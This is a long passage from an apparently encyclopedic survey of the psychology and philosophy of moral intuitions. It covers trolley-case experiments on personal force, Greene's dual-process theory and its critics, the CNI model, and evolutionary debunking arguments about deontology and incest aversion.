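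The small effect that remains without contact is hard to detect in single experiments. Researchers usually look for it by comparing the loop case with the version in which a heavy object behind the man stops the trolley. In a survey that Hauser and colleagues published in 2007, 56 per cent approved in the loop case and 72 per cent in the heavy-object case. Two later studies found no difference, with 89 per cent approving of both cases in one study and 77 per cent in the other. Greene and colleagues attribute the earlier difference to the survey's wording. It called the man on the loop a "heavy object", while the comparison case used that phrase only for the actual object, so people may have disliked the description more than the act. Feltz and May think that most of the studies that found no difference were too small, and their combined estimate stays above zero.

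Some of the studies they collected had nothing to do with violence. In one kind of story, spilled bleach is spreading towards five rare books. Many people think it is worse to save the five by using somebody else's book to divert the bleach than by diverting it in a way that ruins one other book as a side effect. So the distinction appears even when nobody gets hurt. Cushman and Young (2011) offer a partial explanation. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect also changes nonmoral judgments about how intentionally someone caused it, and they give evidence that the moral judgment follows from these.

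Feltz and May describe three ways to read the evidence. A sceptic would say that ordinary people do not really use the distinction, and that the small remaining effect is noise in how the mind works. A defender would say that people do care whether someone dies as a means, and that physical contact makes them notice it, much as opening one's eyes lets one see that a thing is red without being part of the reason for calling it red. An intermediate view is that people care about the combination of physical contact and death as a means, perhaps because it marks an act as violent or shows how deeply the agent is involved in the outcome.

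The defender's reading matters most to the debunker. If pushing only draws attention to something people already care about, then the experiments have found what triggers the judgment, but the judgment is about something else. Feltz and May point out a problem with this reading, which is that philosophers who defend the distinction do not usually think it is so hard to see that people notice it only when someone is pushed.

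### Doubts about the plan, and a man who fights back

Participants may not believe these stories. Someone could condemn the push because he thinks a human body wouldn't stop a trolley, so Joe would kill a sixth person without saving the other five. He would then be judging a different act from the one in the story, and his verdict would tell us little about personal force.

Greene and colleagues tried to measure this. They excluded the 31 people who said they could not or would not suspend disbelief. After the remaining respondents gave their verdicts, the researchers asked them how likely it was that Joe's act would turn out as described, worse or better in real life. People who expected worse results rated the acts as less acceptable, but the main findings held after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. According to Greene, the adjustment narrowed the gap between the ordinary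 switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 per cent. He was replying to Berker, who had written that the team had found a rival explanation "without realizing it". Greene is right on this point, since his team set out to measure that explanation and control for it.

The control is imperfect, and its faults could make the adjustment too large or too small. People may have decided that the push was wrong and then told themselves that it would never have worked, in which case the adjustment removes some of the genuine effect. But a few rough percentages probably do not capture all of a person's doubts, so some of the distortion remains. Bago and colleagues did not adjust for expectations in their main comparison, so these doubts may slightly affect their figures too.

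It helps that the trapdoor and pole cases share most of their implausible physics, since in both the falling workman has to land in the right place and stop the trolley. They differ in the chance of getting him off the bridge at all. A man who feels a pole in his back can brace himself, grab the railing or pull Joe over with him, whereas a man on a trapdoor just falls. Respondents who think about this may expect the push to fail, and the questions about likelihood should detect some of that. They would not detect a dislike of the struggle itself, or a feeling that it is worse to overpower somebody than to drop him unawares.

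Greene and colleagues come close to this idea when they allow that what they call personal force might turn out to be about the possibility of "dynamic interaction between agent and victim". Their experiments cannot rule this out. Neither can the speedboat story, since a passenger can resist an oar but not a sudden acceleration. A version of the footbridge case in which the workman has fainted against a low rail, so that Joe has to push but meets no resistance, would separate the effect of pushing from the effect of the victim's being able to resist.

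Other cases would test how well "personal force" describes what people object to. The researchers leave open whether pulling is the same as pushing, and whether throwing someone counts when the force acts only for a moment. By their definition, a person who fires a gun does not apply personal force, because the explosion drives the bullet. If personal force alone explained people's objections, they should object less to Joe shooting the workman off the bridge than to Joe pushing him off with a pole, which is hard to believe.

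Neither the original footbridge versions nor the replication includes a threat or a trick. Joe might order the workman to jump at gunpoint, or trick him into stepping back onto a loose board. Joe doesn't use muscular force on the workman in either case. If people condemned these acts as firmly as the push, personal force would look like one example of something broader, perhaps violence or overriding another person's will. If people judged them like the trapdoor case, the narrow description would be much better supported.

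### Kamm's Lazy Susan

Greene's earlier attempt to describe what people object to had already failed on a case like this. He originally defined a personal dilemma as one in which the agent seriously harms a particular person by some means other than deflecting an existing threat, and Berker used this definition when he stated the argument from morally irrelevant factors. Frances Kamm's Lazy Susan case meets the definition. Five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. An agent can push the tray to swing them clear, but it will then ram and kill an innocent bystander. The push creates a new threat to a particular person, so the dilemma is personal, but Kamm thinks the push is permissible.

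Berker prefers a version in which the five are on a wheeled platform. The agent pushes the platform out of the trolley's way, and it rolls down a hill and crushes someone. Berker also notes that the definition of "personal" does not match the intuitive idea behind it. Opening a trapdoor from far away starts a new threat, so it counts as personal, although nobody would call it an "up close and personal" killing. The Lazy Susan case supports his first worry about the argument, that personal dilemmas may not be the ones people judge deontologically.

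This problem also affects the early studies that used the definition. Berker reports that Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to sort the dilemmas. Most of the five saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas that appeared in both early experiments. In one, an architect considers pushing his hateful boss off a building to be rid of him, which is simply murder. The brain and response-time data from those studies therefore come from a rather mixed set of dilemmas.

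The newer account handles the Lazy Susan better. Greene and colleagues count a push with a rigid object as personal force, so the agent who rams the bystander with the tray probably uses personal force. But the bystander's death doesn't help save the five, so the case resembles Joe's collision on the narrow bridge, where personal force made no detectable difference. On Berker's hill, gravity supplies the force, and the death is again a side effect. The account predicts approval in both cases. But Kamm's verdict and Berker's expectation that others share it are only philosophers' judgments, and a survey of the case would be a fair test.

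### How much of the footbridge is the push

The experiments support a narrower causal premise than the one debunkers first proposed. When someone kills one person to save five, people object more if the killer moves the victim with his own strength, provided that doing so is part of the plan. The effect of using one's own strength has support from 45 countries, but the evidence that it depends on the plan is good mainly in Western ones. These experiments don't show that emotion is responsible.

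Personal force also does not account for most of the difference between the switch and the footbridge. Bago and colleagues compared the ordinary switch case with the trapdoor beside the workman, neither of which involves a push. In the main analysis, approval was lower for the trapdoor by 1.46 points in the West, 1.47 in the South and 0.99 in the East. Each of these drops is larger than the further drop from replacing the trapdoor with a pole in the same cluster. The researchers call the first drop an effect of intention, but the switch and the trapdoor differ in other ways too. Opening the trapdoor uses the man's body, makes him fall from a height and endangers someone the trolley was not threatening.

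A deontologist could think that one of these differences matters and that personal force does not. The pole and the nearby trapdoor are therefore a much better test pair than the footbridge and the switch. If a model judges the pole and trapdoor cases differently, it is responding to the push or to something very close to it, such as the chance that the workman will resist. A model that judges the footbridge and switch cases differently may be responding to any of half a dozen things, and we couldn't tell which from its verdicts alone.

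## The dual-process explanation of deontological intuitions

The pushing experiments show that people object more when a killer uses his own strength, but they don't show what psychological process leads to the objection. Greene offers his dual-process theory as the explanation. On this theory, someone who reads the footbridge case imagines the push and automatically feels alarm. She can also work out that five deaths are worse than one, but this takes attention and effort. The alarm often influences her more than the reasoning does, so she forbids the push. Imagining someone flip a switch causes little or no alarm, so she follows the reasoning and approves.

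The theory does not depend on what causes the alarm, as Greene (2009) notes in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*. The cause could be physical contact, intention, or intention combined with personal force, among other candidates. Greene also allows that a single mental system could in principle produce the same verdicts, by weighing a few features of the act against the number of lives. The verdicts alone therefore cannot show that there are two processes, so Greene has to rely on brain scans, response times and studies of patients with brain damage.

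### Brain scans

Greene and colleagues started this research with a study published in 2001. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a rough measure of brain activity, while people judged a long series of dilemmas. The scans are too noisy to compare one footbridge case with one switch case, so the researchers needed many dilemmas resembling each. Because they did not yet know which features mattered, they sorted the dilemmas provisionally into personal and impersonal ones.

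When participants considered personal dilemmas, they showed more activity in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, namely the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. When they considered impersonal dilemmas, they showed more activity in areas linked to working memory. These results support the theory only weakly. Each of the two experiments had only nine participants. The areas linked to emotion are also active when people remember their own past or wonder what somebody else is thinking, and a story about pushing a man might well prompt them to do so. The study also compared kinds of dilemma, so it does not show what distinguishes someone who forbids the push from someone who allows it.

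In 2004 the team compared verdicts instead. They picked out the personal dilemmas that a participant had taken a long time to answer, assuming that the participant had found these hard. Slow answers were associated with more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict between possible answers, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports deliberate control. Among these hard cases, the dorsolateral area was more active when participants gave the consequentialist answer than when they gave the deontological one.

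Greene takes this to mean that people need cognitive control to override their emotional alarm. But they might also need it to give an answer they know will sound callous, however they reached it. Researchers cannot easily distinguish these two explanations by scanning people's brains during the judgment.

### Response times and distraction

The 2001 study also found that participants took longer to approve of a personal harm than to condemn it, as one would expect if they first had to overcome their alarm. In 2009, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues showed that this difference came from the choice of dilemmas. Some of the personal dilemmas, such as the one about the architect and his hated boss, offered no serious case for doing the harm. People condemned these acts quickly and almost unanimously, which lowered the average time for condemnation but hardly changed the average for approval. When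 McGuire's team looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, such as the footbridge, the difference disappeared.

Greene called the reanalysis an excellent piece of detective work and conceded that his response times did not support the theory. But he rejected the team's claim that the theory as a whole lacked support, because they had ignored a newer study. In 2008, he and other colleagues had asked people to judge difficult personal dilemmas while watching digits scroll across the screen and pressing a button whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed people's consequentialist answers but had no reliable effect on the speed of their deontological ones.

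McGuire's objection does not apply to this study, which used only difficult dilemmas. But the distracted participants gave about as many consequentialist answers as the undistracted ones. If such answers depended on effortful thought, distraction should have prevented some of them, unless participants took the extra time they needed.

The theory also had to explain why consequentialist answers did not take longer when participants were not distracted. Greene's team divided the participants in the 2008 study by how often they gave such answers. Without distraction, those who often gave consequentialist answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while the others gave them more slowly. Distraction slowed the consequentialist answers of both groups. Greene suggests that some additional process speeds up these answers in people who favour them. He proposed this process only after seeing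 the results, and the explanation may just be that some people find the consequentialist answer obvious.

Studies of individual differences fit the theory better. Greene cites three in which people gave more consequentialist answers if they enjoyed thinking, thought more reflectively or could hold more information in mind. These are only correlations, though, and people who enjoy thinking may differ from others in many ways, including their moral views.

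### Patients who feel less

The best evidence that emotion plays a role comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Some early studies tested them with the Iowa Gambling Task, a game that simulates risky choices. *The cognitive neuroscience of moral judgment and decision making* recounts that they make poor choices in the game, and that bodily measures indicate they lack the feelings that guide healthy players.

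Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave moral dilemmas to six patients with this damage. According to Greene, the patients made about five times as many consequentialist judgments as the comparison group in the difficult personal cases. Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in other patients with damage to this region, as did Mendez and colleagues in people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often dulls emotion. Valdesolo and DeSteno found a milder version of the pattern in healthy people by putting them in a good mood before they judged the footbridge case.

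These results support the claim that emotion helps produce the verdict against pushing. They are much weaker evidence that reasoning produces the opposite verdict. Someone who no longer minds the thought of pushing a person may approve of it for that reason alone, without doing more reasoning than anyone else.

Evidence of an opposite effect would better support the claim that there are two processes. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene cites studies in which patients with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and imagination, gave many more deontological answers than healthy people. Patients with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala also gave more. If damage in one place makes people more consequentialist and damage in another makes them less so, a single process that works better or worse can't easily explain both effects. However, the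 groups of patients are small, and Greene notes a conflicting result on the hippocampus.

### Consequentialist answers without deliberation

In the original theory, a person starts with the deontological response and may then reason her way to the consequentialist one. Bago and De Neys tested this sequence in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). Participants first answered each dilemma under time pressure while keeping other material in mind, which left them little chance to deliberate. They then saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer. When the final answer was consequentialist, the first answer had already been consequentialist in more than 70 per cent of cases.

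Most consequentialist answers therefore did not come from correcting a deontological first reaction. Bago and De Neys concluded that people have competing deontological and consequentialist intuitions, and that the stronger one usually determines the verdict. Perhaps a few seconds are enough to compare five with one, even with a distraction, as a defender of the older theory could say. But reasoning this quick and easy is not the slow, effortful process that was supposed to overcome the alarm.

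By 2023, as evidence accumulated, Greene had accepted that the two responses come to mind about equally quickly. He still thinks that they come from different processes, mainly because of the evidence from the patients. To describe the difference, he borrows a distinction from computer science that the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett had independently applied to moral judgment.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, explains the distinction with rats. In model-based learning, a rat builds a map of a maze, including where the cheese is, and uses it to choose a route. If the cheese moves, the rat can update its map and go somewhere else. A model-free learner instead attaches a good or bad feeling to each action in each place, according to how such actions have turned out before. A rat that found cheese after turning right out of a red room feels an urge to turn right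 whenever it is in a red room, without any idea of what lies beyond.

Psychologists can test which kind of learning guides an animal by removing the value of the reward. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and put it back by the lever. In some conditions, it keeps pressing. A rat that was pressing to get food would stop, so the pressing must have acquired a value of its own.

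On this account, people condemn the push because they have attached a bad feeling to acts of that type. They approve of it when they represent what it will cause and value the outcome. Both responses can be quick, and both involve feeling, since a person must care about the five lives to want to save them. The account explains why damage to the hippocampus might reduce consequentialist answers, since someone who has trouble imagining an outcome may give it less weight. The theory is now rather different from the earlier version, which contrasted emotion with reason. Greene still calls the consequentialist response more rational, but the distinction between the two kinds of learning does not by itself justify that description.

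### The CNI model

All the studies so far share a problem that better timing or scanning would not fix. They count refusing to push as deontological and approving of it as consequentialist, and Dale and Gawronski point out that this leaves two things unclear. First, someone who refuses more often than others may care more about the rule against killing or less about the five lives. Second, the consequentialist option is always to act and the deontological one is to do nothing. A person who approves of pulling the lever to save five people might approve just as readily if it saved only one, in which case the number of lives does not affect his answer.

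*Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* (Gawronski et al., 2017) introduced the CNI model, which separately measures people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their general preference for inaction. It requires four kinds of dilemma instead of one. In two of them, a moral norm forbids the act, as in pushing the man to his death. The push might save five lives, or it might only save somebody from a broken leg. In the other two, a norm demands the act, as when a captain can stop his ship for a man who has fallen overboard. Stopping might only delay some cargo, or it might cause the deaths of five patients he is rushing to hospital.

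In the model, a response follows the consequences with probability *C*. If it does not, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. An *I* of 0.5 means no general preference between acting and not acting, and a higher value means reluctance to act. Adding the probabilities of the routes that lead to action gives one equation for each kind of dilemma.

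| Kind of dilemma | Probability of acting | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, which has the better outcome | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 40% | 40% |
| Norm forbids the act, which has the worse outcome | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 20% | 20% |
| Norm demands the act, which has the better outcome | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 80% | 40% |
| Norm demands the act, which has the worse outcome | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 60% | 20% |

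The two groups are invented. An ordinary footbridge study uses only dilemmas like those in the top row, where both groups refuse to act 60 per cent of the time, so a researcher would call them equally deontological. With the other rows, we can calculate that the groups differ in *N* and *I*. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves *C*, which is 0.2 in both groups. Subtracting the first row from the third leaves (1 − *C*)*N*. For group A this is 0.4, and dividing by 0.8 gives an *N* of 0.5. For group B it is zero, so *N* is zero. The second row then gives an *I* of 0.5 for group A and 0.75 for group B.

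Members of group A care about norms and have no general reluctance to act, whereas members of group B are simply reluctant to act. Members of group B refuse to push the man, but most of them would also leave the sailor in the water when stopping would require almost no sacrifice. An emotional respect for the victim's rights therefore does not explain their refusal to push.

When Gawronski and colleagues distracted people with a second task, participants' preference for inaction increased, but their sensitivity to consequences did not reliably change. Greene's theory predicts that distraction weakens the response to consequences. In a 2018 series of experiments on mood, happiness made people less sensitive to norms without affecting their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction, while sadness and anger had no detectable effect. The happiness result fits Greene's theory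 better, since it connects a feeling with the norm-based part of the verdict.

Luke, Neumann and Gawronski found in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms but not reliably more sensitive to consequences. Such people had seemed to be good consequentialists in ordinary trolley studies, though it is hard to believe that they cared unusually deeply about saving the five. The same doubt applies to the patients with brain damage, who may approve of the push because they are indifferent to the norm against it.

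Dale and Gawronski take these findings to undermine the dual-process theory. That conclusion depends on how well the model measures what it is meant to measure, which is disputed. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*, criticised the model's assumptions, its dilemmas and the stability of its results. A researcher may think that a norm obliges the captain to stop, while many respondents think that no such norm applies when five patients are dying. The researcher would then count the respondents' considered view of the norm as indifference to it.

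The parameter values also depend on the order of the steps. If the model let norms decide first and consequences second, it would fit group A's answers equally well, but *N* would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and *C* would rise from 0.2 to about 0.33. So whether *C* is larger than *N* does not straightforwardly show whether consequences or norms matter more to people. Comparisons between groups may still hold. Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin's reanalyses had not used the CNI model, and that proper analyses gave consistent findings whichever version they used.

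The model also depends on a more basic assumption, that *C*, *N* and *I* keep the same values across the four kinds of dilemma. Without it, the subtractions would make no sense. *Invariance Violations and the CNI Model of Moral Judgments* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2024) tested this assumption by letting people skip a dilemma, and found that it failed. This weakens the case that Dale and Gawronski build on the model's estimates. But the original ambiguity remains, because it concerns what one can infer from a refusal to push, with or without the model.

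The evidence therefore supports some parts of the dual-process theory better than others. Studies of patients give good support to the claim that emotion contributes to the verdict against pushing, and there is decent evidence for more than one process. The claim that consequentialist answers are slow corrections of a quick first reaction is almost certainly wrong, and Greene has given it up. It is also doubtful that consequentialist answers generally come from reasoning about the greater good, since some probably come from indifference to the victim or a readiness to act.

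### The camera and the unfamiliar problem

Greene has used the dual-process theory to reach a stronger conclusion than the argument from morally irrelevant factors allows. That argument, which he calls the direct route, leaves open which trolley verdict is at fault. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2015, first published in 2014), he takes an "indirect route" and tries to say in general when people should trust their automatic responses.

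Greene compares automatic responses to a digital camera's preset modes for portraits and landscapes, which are quick and usually give good pictures. He compares deliberate reasoning to the camera's manual mode, which is slower and easier to get wrong but can cope with conditions the manufacturer did not foresee. He thinks neither is better in general. A sensible photographer uses the presets most of the time and switches to manual when the scene is unusual.

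In moral matters, Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Automatic responses work well only after trial and error has shaped them, so it would be what he calls a cognitive miracle if they worked well on such problems. The argument then runs:

1. Automatic emotional responses mostly support deontological judgments, while conscious reasoning mostly supports consequentialist ones.
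2. On unfamiliar problems, people should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.
3. Trolley cases and many public controversies are unfamiliar problems.
4. So on these problems, people should trust their deontological judgments less and their consequentialist judgments more.

Greene offers two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it results from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do in a way that does not seem to come from disagreement about nonmoral facts. The second sign includes some very familiar problems. People have disagreed for centuries, for example, about whether to keep a promise to a dying friend when breaking it would do more good. The first sign is hard to apply to the footbridge case, because trolleys are recent but pushing someone to his death is not, and it is unclear which description should count. Dale's criticism in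 *Neurons and normativity* (2020) focuses on Greene's notion of unfamiliarity.

The problem with the dual-process theory also affects the first step. If many people reach the consequentialist answer by intuition, a warning against intuitions applies to their answer too. Psychologists who study logic and probability have often associated deliberate thinking with correct answers, so someone who learns that consequentialist judgments are deliberate may conclude that they are correct. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) warns against this inference and argues against associating deliberate thinking with either correct answers or consequentialist judgments.

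### What a justification would have to do

Lott grants the psychology for the sake of argument but denies that it can settle whether a deontological principle is justified. His example is the principle of double effect, which is stricter about intended harms than about foreseen ones. Greene says this principle was written to fit people's intuitions about cases and therefore cannot justify them. In support, he cites an experiment in which the order of trolley cases affected the verdicts of both philosophers and other people. Philosophers who saw a switch case first were also more likely to endorse double effect. Greene concludes that they were adjusting their principles to match verdicts they had already reached.

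Lott agrees that a principle gains little if its only merit is that it summarises intuitions. But he says we can see this without knowing anything about the brain, and that double effect may have other merits. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats the victim as material for his own plans, which is a bad way for free and equal people to treat one another. Ralph Wedgwood argued that an agent is more deeply involved in what he intends than in what he only foresees, so a bad effect counts more heavily against his act if he intends it. The psychology is unnecessary whether or not such defences work, because people have a reason to accept the principle if either one does, whatever caused the intuition, and reason to doubt it if none does.

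Quinn's ideal, however, may appeal to us only because of the same automatic responses. Lott replies that no experiment shows this and that Greene does not discuss such defences. There is more to Quinn's ideal than verdicts about trolleys, but Lott is wrong to treat a defence of a principle as either succeeding or failing. Most defences are somewhat persuasive, partly because they give the verdicts people expected. Evidence that those verdicts came from an unreliable source should then reduce people's confidence in the defence.

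Lott allows that psychology can show that people's judgments respond to features they themselves consider irrelevant, such as personal force. This role is more modest than the one Greene wanted psychology to play, and it belongs to the direct route.

### Solutions to which problem?

Königs (2018), in *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, accepts that the indirect route makes real use of the theory but thinks that it doesn't address the dispute between deontologists and consequentialists. Greene treats morality as a way of solving problems, such as getting groups with different values to live together, so his argument is about which responses are effective means. The two sides disagree about ends and about what one may do in pursuit of them, and an argument that assumes a goal cannot resolve that disagreement.

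He also doubts that moral responses improve by trial and error even on familiar problems. A child who touches a hot stove gets burned and learns to avoid it, but someone who is wrong about abortion or capital punishment feels no comparable pain and may never find out. Cultures can likewise preserve a norm because it suits powerful people or makes a good story. If this is right, Greene's trust in automatic responses to familiar problems needs as much defence as his distrust of them elsewhere.

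Switching to the manual mode would not necessarily lead to consequentialism either. People who think hard about the footbridge case often ask whether saving more lives is all that matters, and careful thought can lead them to say no. Königs adds that a deliberate judgment can still overlook something important. If the person on the side track is the agent's own child, a calculation that counts six equal lives might leave out a fact that most people would consider relevant. And if the problem is conflict between groups, a simple norm of tolerance might do as much good as general acceptance of consequentialism, which is unlikely anyway.

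Greene can reply that he offers a practical guide to handling disagreement and does not claim to prove consequentialism true. This reply would make his argument easier to defend, but the argument would no longer give someone who believes that pushing is wrong much reason to think this belief is false or unsupported.

### Intuitions that learn

In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), Peter Railton argues against the comparison with presets, drawing on research which suggests that the emotional system learns and is flexible. His main example is a fictional defence lawyer who has presented strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She increasingly feels that she should drop her usual detached manner and speak from the heart. She does, and she wins. Her feeling drew on years of experience that she could not have put into words, and was neither a reflex nor the conclusion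 of an argument.

Railton applies this to Haidt's story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using contraception, and are happy with the result. People condemn them and then struggle to explain why, which some psychologists take to show that the condemnation is foolish. Railton answers that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship. The good outcome does not make the risk sensible, and people may be responding to the risk even if they cannot name it. Railton (2017) later applies a model-based account of learning to morality.

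This is a serious difficulty for anyone who dismisses an intuition because the person who has it cannot defend it, but it does not show that a particular intuition is sound. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions still owe some reason for trusting them, even if a sophisticated process produced them.

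Greene mostly agrees with Railton about how people learn, but disagrees about how much confidence this should give them in their intuitions. He improves his camera analogy by imagining a camera that adjusts its presets according to which photographs its owner keeps. The camera would get better over time, but the owner would still be stuck with its current presets when taking a picture. Similarly, someone who considers the footbridge case may override her horror but cannot make it go away.

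Greene says learned intuitions are reliable only if two conditions hold. First, the cases a person learned from must resemble the cases she now judges. Fishing in the Caribbean may prepare someone for fishing in the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Second, the feedback must reward what she values. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot taste will learn to like that food more and more.

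The footbridge case seems to fail the first condition. In ordinary life, pushing people off high places kills them and saves nobody, so a good learner will come to feel strongly against it. The footbridge case keeps the push but changes its usual result. Greene describes the resulting intuition as a right answer to the wrong question. A defender of the intuition could answer that the feeling was never only about consequences, and that people learn from experience that others resent being used even when it does some good. Greene's diagnosis assumes that the feedback that trained the intuition was about good and bad outcomes. If it was also about how people ought to treat each other, the footbridge case may be less unusual than it looks.

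Greene once suggested that the alarm at personal violence was an innate response specific to that kind of harm. He now thinks that learning over a lifetime matters more, and that any genetic influence works through more general systems. He does not think this change makes the intuition more trustworthy. Like learned fears, inherited ones come from trial and error, though over many generations instead of one, and our ancestors were no more likely than we are to have encountered a case in which pushing a man to his death saved five others.

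## Evolutionary explanations of moral intuitions

Greene once proposed that people have an innate alarm at personal violence, and he and Singer gave an evolutionary explanation for it. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could hurt one another only by hitting, pushing or strangling, or by using a stick or a stone. Natural selection favoured a strong, immediate reaction against such acts. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch, so no comparable reaction to that way of killing evolved. Philosophers have used evolutionary accounts against many intuitions besides the one about pushing, arguing that a moral judgment loses its support if evolution would have led people to make it whether or not it was true.

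### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces such arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: people believe a moral claim because they have an intuition that it is true, and evolution explains why they have the intuition.
- Epistemic premise: evolution does not track moral truth.
- Conclusion: people are not justified in believing the claim.

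Tossing a coin is the simplest example of a process that does not track the truth. Someone who learned that she had formed a belief this way could not reasonably keep it on that basis. The argument is therefore undercutting, and both sides of a dispute may hold beliefs that have debunking explanations.

The causal premise requires more than showing that something influenced a belief. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease did influence him, it may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or driven him to look for good reasons, which he then found. The influence undermines his belief only if it left no room for good reasons to contribute. Kahane thinks that the evolutionary explanations philosophers offer are still far from establishing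 this in detail, though a debunker may only have to show that it is much more plausible than the alternative.

The debunker does not have to identify the right evolutionary explanation. If an intuition spread by chance rather than because it helped anyone survive, it has even less connection with the truth. But her argument does require an innate disposition that pushes people strongly towards the belief. This is awkward for an evolutionary argument about the footbridge case, because Greene now thinks that learning during a person's lifetime matters more.

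The epistemic premise also assumes what Kahane calls objectivism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If our own deepest concerns are the source of value, there are no independent moral truths for them to track. Bernard Williams, who opposed utilitarianism and rejected objectivism, therefore had no reason to be impressed by Greene and Singer's evolutionary argument. This also means that someone might have to change her mind about pushing the man merely because she changed her mind about the nature of moral truth. Greene's argument about juries avoids this odd consequence because it relies only on a feature that people themselves consider irrelevant.

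### One intuition or all of them

Greene and Singer use the evolutionary argument selectively, against deontological intuitions, but other philosophers have used it against other intuitions. People would rather have had a severe pain in the past than have a milder one in the future. Derek Parfit thought this preference irrational and pointed out that it has an obvious evolutionary explanation. He thought that, given this explanation, we cannot cite the fact that everyone has the preference as evidence for it, since we would all have it whether or not it was justified. But he did not think the explanation shows that the preference is unjustified. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because an evolutionary explanation may remove the only support for a belief that rests on intuition alone. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter make a similar argument about self-interest. Animals that care more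 about themselves leave more offspring, so we can explain why people think they have a special reason to care about their own pain without supposing that they have recognized a truth about it.

The two premises can be applied to any class of intuitions, and *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) applies them to everything people value. Street argues against realism, the view that there are truths about value independent of what anyone values, which is roughly what Kahane calls objectivism. Natural selection has clearly had an enormous influence on human values, since creatures that valued death would have left few descendants. Street asks realists how this influence is related to the independent truths.

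If realists say that there is no relation between evolutionary pressures on our values and the independent truths about value, then evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were mostly correct. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, they are making a scientific claim that Street thinks is poor. Parents who valued their children's survival had more surviving children, which explains why people value it now, whether or not it is independently valuable. Street therefore recommends giving up realism.

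Richard Joyce makes a similar argument about moral beliefs alone but draws a different conclusion. He thinks moral claims purport to state independent truths, so the argument leaves them all unjustified, though we may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction. Kahane points out that selective debunkers can accept neither conclusion. On Street's view there are no independent truths for deontological intuitions to get wrong, and on Joyce's view the intuition in favour of saving the five is as unjustified as the one against pushing.

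Realists have since tried to avoid the dilemma. *Reason monolithism* (2023) reports that the version of realism T. M. Scanlon defends needs no tracking relation and so avoids the dilemma as Street stated it, but then presents another version of the dilemma that does apply to it. Several philosophers have also treated the biology as almost irrelevant, as though the dispute were only about what one can know of independent truths. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, disagrees, because the global arguments make substantive claims about how moral judgments evolved, and those claims could be false. The same is true of selective arguments, and psychologists have tested the evolutionary claim behind one of them in some detail.

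### The argument about sibling incest

Greene's argument about the half-brother and half-sister who fell in love as adults starts from an evolutionary explanation of the aversion to incest, which relies on the fact that close relatives are more likely to share harmful genes. Greene notes that the explanation proves nothing by itself, and he adds two premises:

1. People oppose incest between consenting adults because in our ancestors' environment it made genetic disease in children more likely.
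2. If a behaviour was harmful in our ancestors' environment, this is irrelevant to whether it is acceptable now, unless it also causes similar harm now.
3. Incest between consenting adults who use reliable contraception is not harmful on the whole.
4. So, insofar as it is not harmful and nobody can justify condemning it without relying on intuition, we have no reason to believe that it is wrong.

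Unlike Kahane's form, Greene's argument does not rely on the claim that evolution is insensitive to moral truth. Premise 2 is compatible with the aversion having responded to a real danger in the past, and according to premise 3 that danger is now absent. The aversion is like a smoke alarm that goes off when someone makes toast. Because Greene objects that the aversion is misfiring, his argument does not automatically extend to every other product of evolution.

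Each premise is open to dispute. Railton's view that siblings who sleep together recklessly endanger their relationship is an objection to premise 3. The conclusion also counts only justifications that do not rest on intuition. This requirement is strict, and the belief that pain is bad might not meet it either.

### Growing up together

Experiments can partly test Premise 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Haidt asked people why they condemned the siblings in his story, some mentioned the risk of birth defects, though the story nearly ruled it out. Their answers fit Greene's explanation. But people may have just given the best-known argument against incest, so better evidence would show that the strength of the judgment depends on a factor that only an evolutionary account predicts would matter.

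In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together develop a sexual aversion to each other, whether or not they are related. In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) say the most striking earlier evidence for this is Arthur Wolf's study of Chinese and Taiwanese families that adopted a young girl as a future wife for their son. These marriages ended in divorce more often than others and produced fewer children, most clearly when the couple had lived together during the first three years of life.

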